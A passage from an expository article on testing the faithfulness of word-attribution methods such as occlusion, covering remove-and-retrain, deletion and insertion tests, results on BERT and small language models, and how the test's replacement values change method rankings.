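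The training data also contains texts with only one token of a pair, which Bastings and colleagues added so that the special tokens would not stand out as unnatural. A text with one token missing is therefore closer to these classifiers' training data than (0, 0) was to that of the arithmetic networks. A cue that occurred twice would be harder for occlusion to detect, since zeroing one copy would leave the other. Earlier researchers found BERT using ratings such as "7/10" as a shortcut in film reviews, and a review could easily repeat its rating.

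### Removing words and retraining

Another approach makes the altered texts familiar by training a new classifier on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", for image classifiers. For text it works as follows:

1. Score the words in every training and test text.
2. Remove the highest-scoring words, for example the top 10 per cent of each text.
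3. Train a new classifier on the shortened training texts.
4. Measure its accuracy on the shortened test texts.

If the scores identify useful words, removing those words should lower accuracy more than removing random words. In the image experiments, accuracy fell far more without retraining than with it. Much of the drop in an ordinary deletion test can therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information.

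*Double Trouble* reports results for occlusion with deletion, using a BERT classifier that was 92.66 per cent accurate on the two-label treebank. After the top 10 per cent of words were removed and the classifier was retrained, average accuracy was 74.59 per cent with occlusion's ranking and 76.22 per cent with input marginalization's. Lower is better here, and the difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.037$). The methods did not differ significantly when 20 or 30 per cent of the words were missing, or when BERT filled the gaps. Occlusion did at least as well as the more elaborate method in a test that gives it no automatic advantage.

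The comparison took 60 training runs, with five classifiers trained for each combination of two methods, three amounts of removal and two ways of removing words. Sarpong and Commey consider retraining one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness, but note that the computation it requires has limited it to small experiments.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose a newsgroup classifier relies on the surname Kolstad. Removing the name from all the posts and retraining might leave accuracy unchanged, because the new classifier can recognize electronics posts from other words, even though the original classifier used the name. Similarly, zeroing GloVe's dimension 31 damaged the trained network, but a retrained network did not need it.

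*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) addresses this redundancy with a recursive version of the test. After each removal, the classifier is retrained and used to score the remaining words again, and the next group is removed. If "masterpiece" and "flawless" each reveal a review's sentiment, the first round might remove one and the second round the other. This measures more fairly how well the method finds useful words, but from the second round on, the scores apply to retrained classifiers instead of the original.

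Removing words can also reveal the label. Suppose each word is scored by how much it supports the review's true class, and "boring" scores high in negative reviews but low in positive ones, where it appears in phrases like "never boring". Removing the highest-scoring words then takes "boring" out of the negative reviews and leaves it in the positive ones. The retrained classifier could learn that "boring" is a sign of a positive review. Its accuracy would stay high, so the attribution method would look worse than it is.

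### Current language models

Recent comparisons still rely mainly on tests that remove words. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, whose own method mostly matched or beat occlusion, uses four measures:

| Measure | What it compares | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion curve | Output as the top-ranked tokens disappear one after another | Larger average fall |
| Comprehensiveness | Output with and without the top-ranked tokens | Larger fall |
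| Sufficiency | Output for the full prompt and for the top-ranked tokens alone | Smaller fall |
| Infidelity | Predicted and actual change after random alterations | Smaller squared error |

The first three measures depend on removing or replacing chosen tokens, so occlusion can benefit from the same circularity as before. Infidelity is a harder test for occlusion because it penalizes the scores whenever words interact, even if each single score is exactly right. If a random alteration removes several words, the predicted change is usually the sum of their scores. For "moving" and "funny" the sum is 0.9, but removing both lowers the log-odds by 3.0, so the squared error is 4.4.

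The experiment is also small, with seven prompts and six models, the largest of which has 1.7 billion parameters. The comparison appears only in charts. The results support the view that occlusion is still competitive with other methods on small language models, but they can't rank the methods precisely.

*ICE* tests faithfulness across seven language models and six languages. In every language, the results depend on what replaces the removed words, for both attention and gradient scores. The choice of attribution method changed the results by under 2.1 per cent on IMDb reviews, which are long, compared with 11.8 per cent on the treebank's short sentences. A test on short sentences may therefore exaggerate how much the choice of method matters for long documents.

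*XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) uses zeroing to check a different method, Expected Gradients, a relative of integrated gradients that averages over many comparison texts. The paper uses Expected Gradients to find which tokens influence a classifier's uncertainty instead of its answer. The classifiers answer four-option medical exam questions and output how much probability they leave undecided between an answer and its alternatives.

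They then zeroed the top-ranked token's embedding, measured the size of the change in uncertainty, up or down, and compared it with the average for 20 randomly chosen tokens. Over 100 questions, zeroing the top token changed the uncertainty by 0.038 more than that average for SmolLM3-3B and 0.045 more for Llama-2-7B, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95 per cent intervals for these differences, 0.024 to 0.053 and 0.030 to 0.062, are clearly above zero.

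The random tokens are an easy comparison to beat because they can include words such as "of", while the top token may be a symptom. Achara and colleagues say that the result shows sensitivity to zeroing but does not show that the method finds medically relevant evidence.

It is also unclear why they didn't use occlusion throughout. The check treats the size of the occlusion effect as the standard, so ranking all the tokens by that effect would have given the best possible result. It would also have taken less compute. The prompts had at most 512 tokens, so zeroing each token in turn would have taken at most 513 forward passes. Expected Gradients used 512 samples per question for SmolLM3 and 3,072 for Llama, each with a forward and a backward pass. Only a test that doesn't use zeroing could give a reason to prefer Expected Gradients.

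### How the test's replacement changes the ranking

The clearest evidence that the test's own replacement can strongly affect the results comes from image research. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 photographs. The ranking of the methods changed substantially when they repeated the tests with different replacements, including zeros, average values, blurring and noise. Someone promoting a particular method could therefore choose a replacement that favours it.

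They also prove that the optimal attribution method depends on the perturbation used in the test, even for a linear model. Zeroing an input $x_i$ with weight $w_i$ changes the output by $w_i x_i$, so occlusion, gradient times input and integrated gradients are all optimal in a test that uses zeros. Adding random noise $\xi$ to $x_i$ instead changes the output by $w_i \xi$, which doesn't depend on $x_i$, so plain gradients are optimal in that test.

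If one input has a weight of 2 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 1, zeroing changes the output by 0.2 for the first and 1 for the second. Adding noise that averages 0.5 changes it by 1 and 0.5, so the order reverses. Both orders are valid, because zeroing measures what each input contributes to this prediction, while noise measures how strongly the model reacts to a disturbance. Zeroing is better suited to finding what a word contributed, provided the model handles zeros sensibly.

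A related test called insertion starts with an image made entirely of the replacement and restores the most important parts first. Its rankings were more stable, but this was because about 80 per cent of the score came from images far outside the training distribution, so the test mostly measured how soon each method returned the model to familiar inputs. In the deletion test, most of the score came from the early steps, when the image was still close to normal. This is a reason to prefer deletion tests that remove only a few words, like those of Arras and colleagues.

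None of the standard replacements that Picard and colleagues tried both removed information well and kept the images familiar. Filling the gap with realistic content didn't solve the problem, because it can put back the information that was removed. In one example, a classifier recognizes a husky by the snow behind it. When the test removes the snow, an image generator fills the gap with new snow, so the prediction is unlikely to change. The same thing happens in text when BERT restores a hidden word that the classifier was using.
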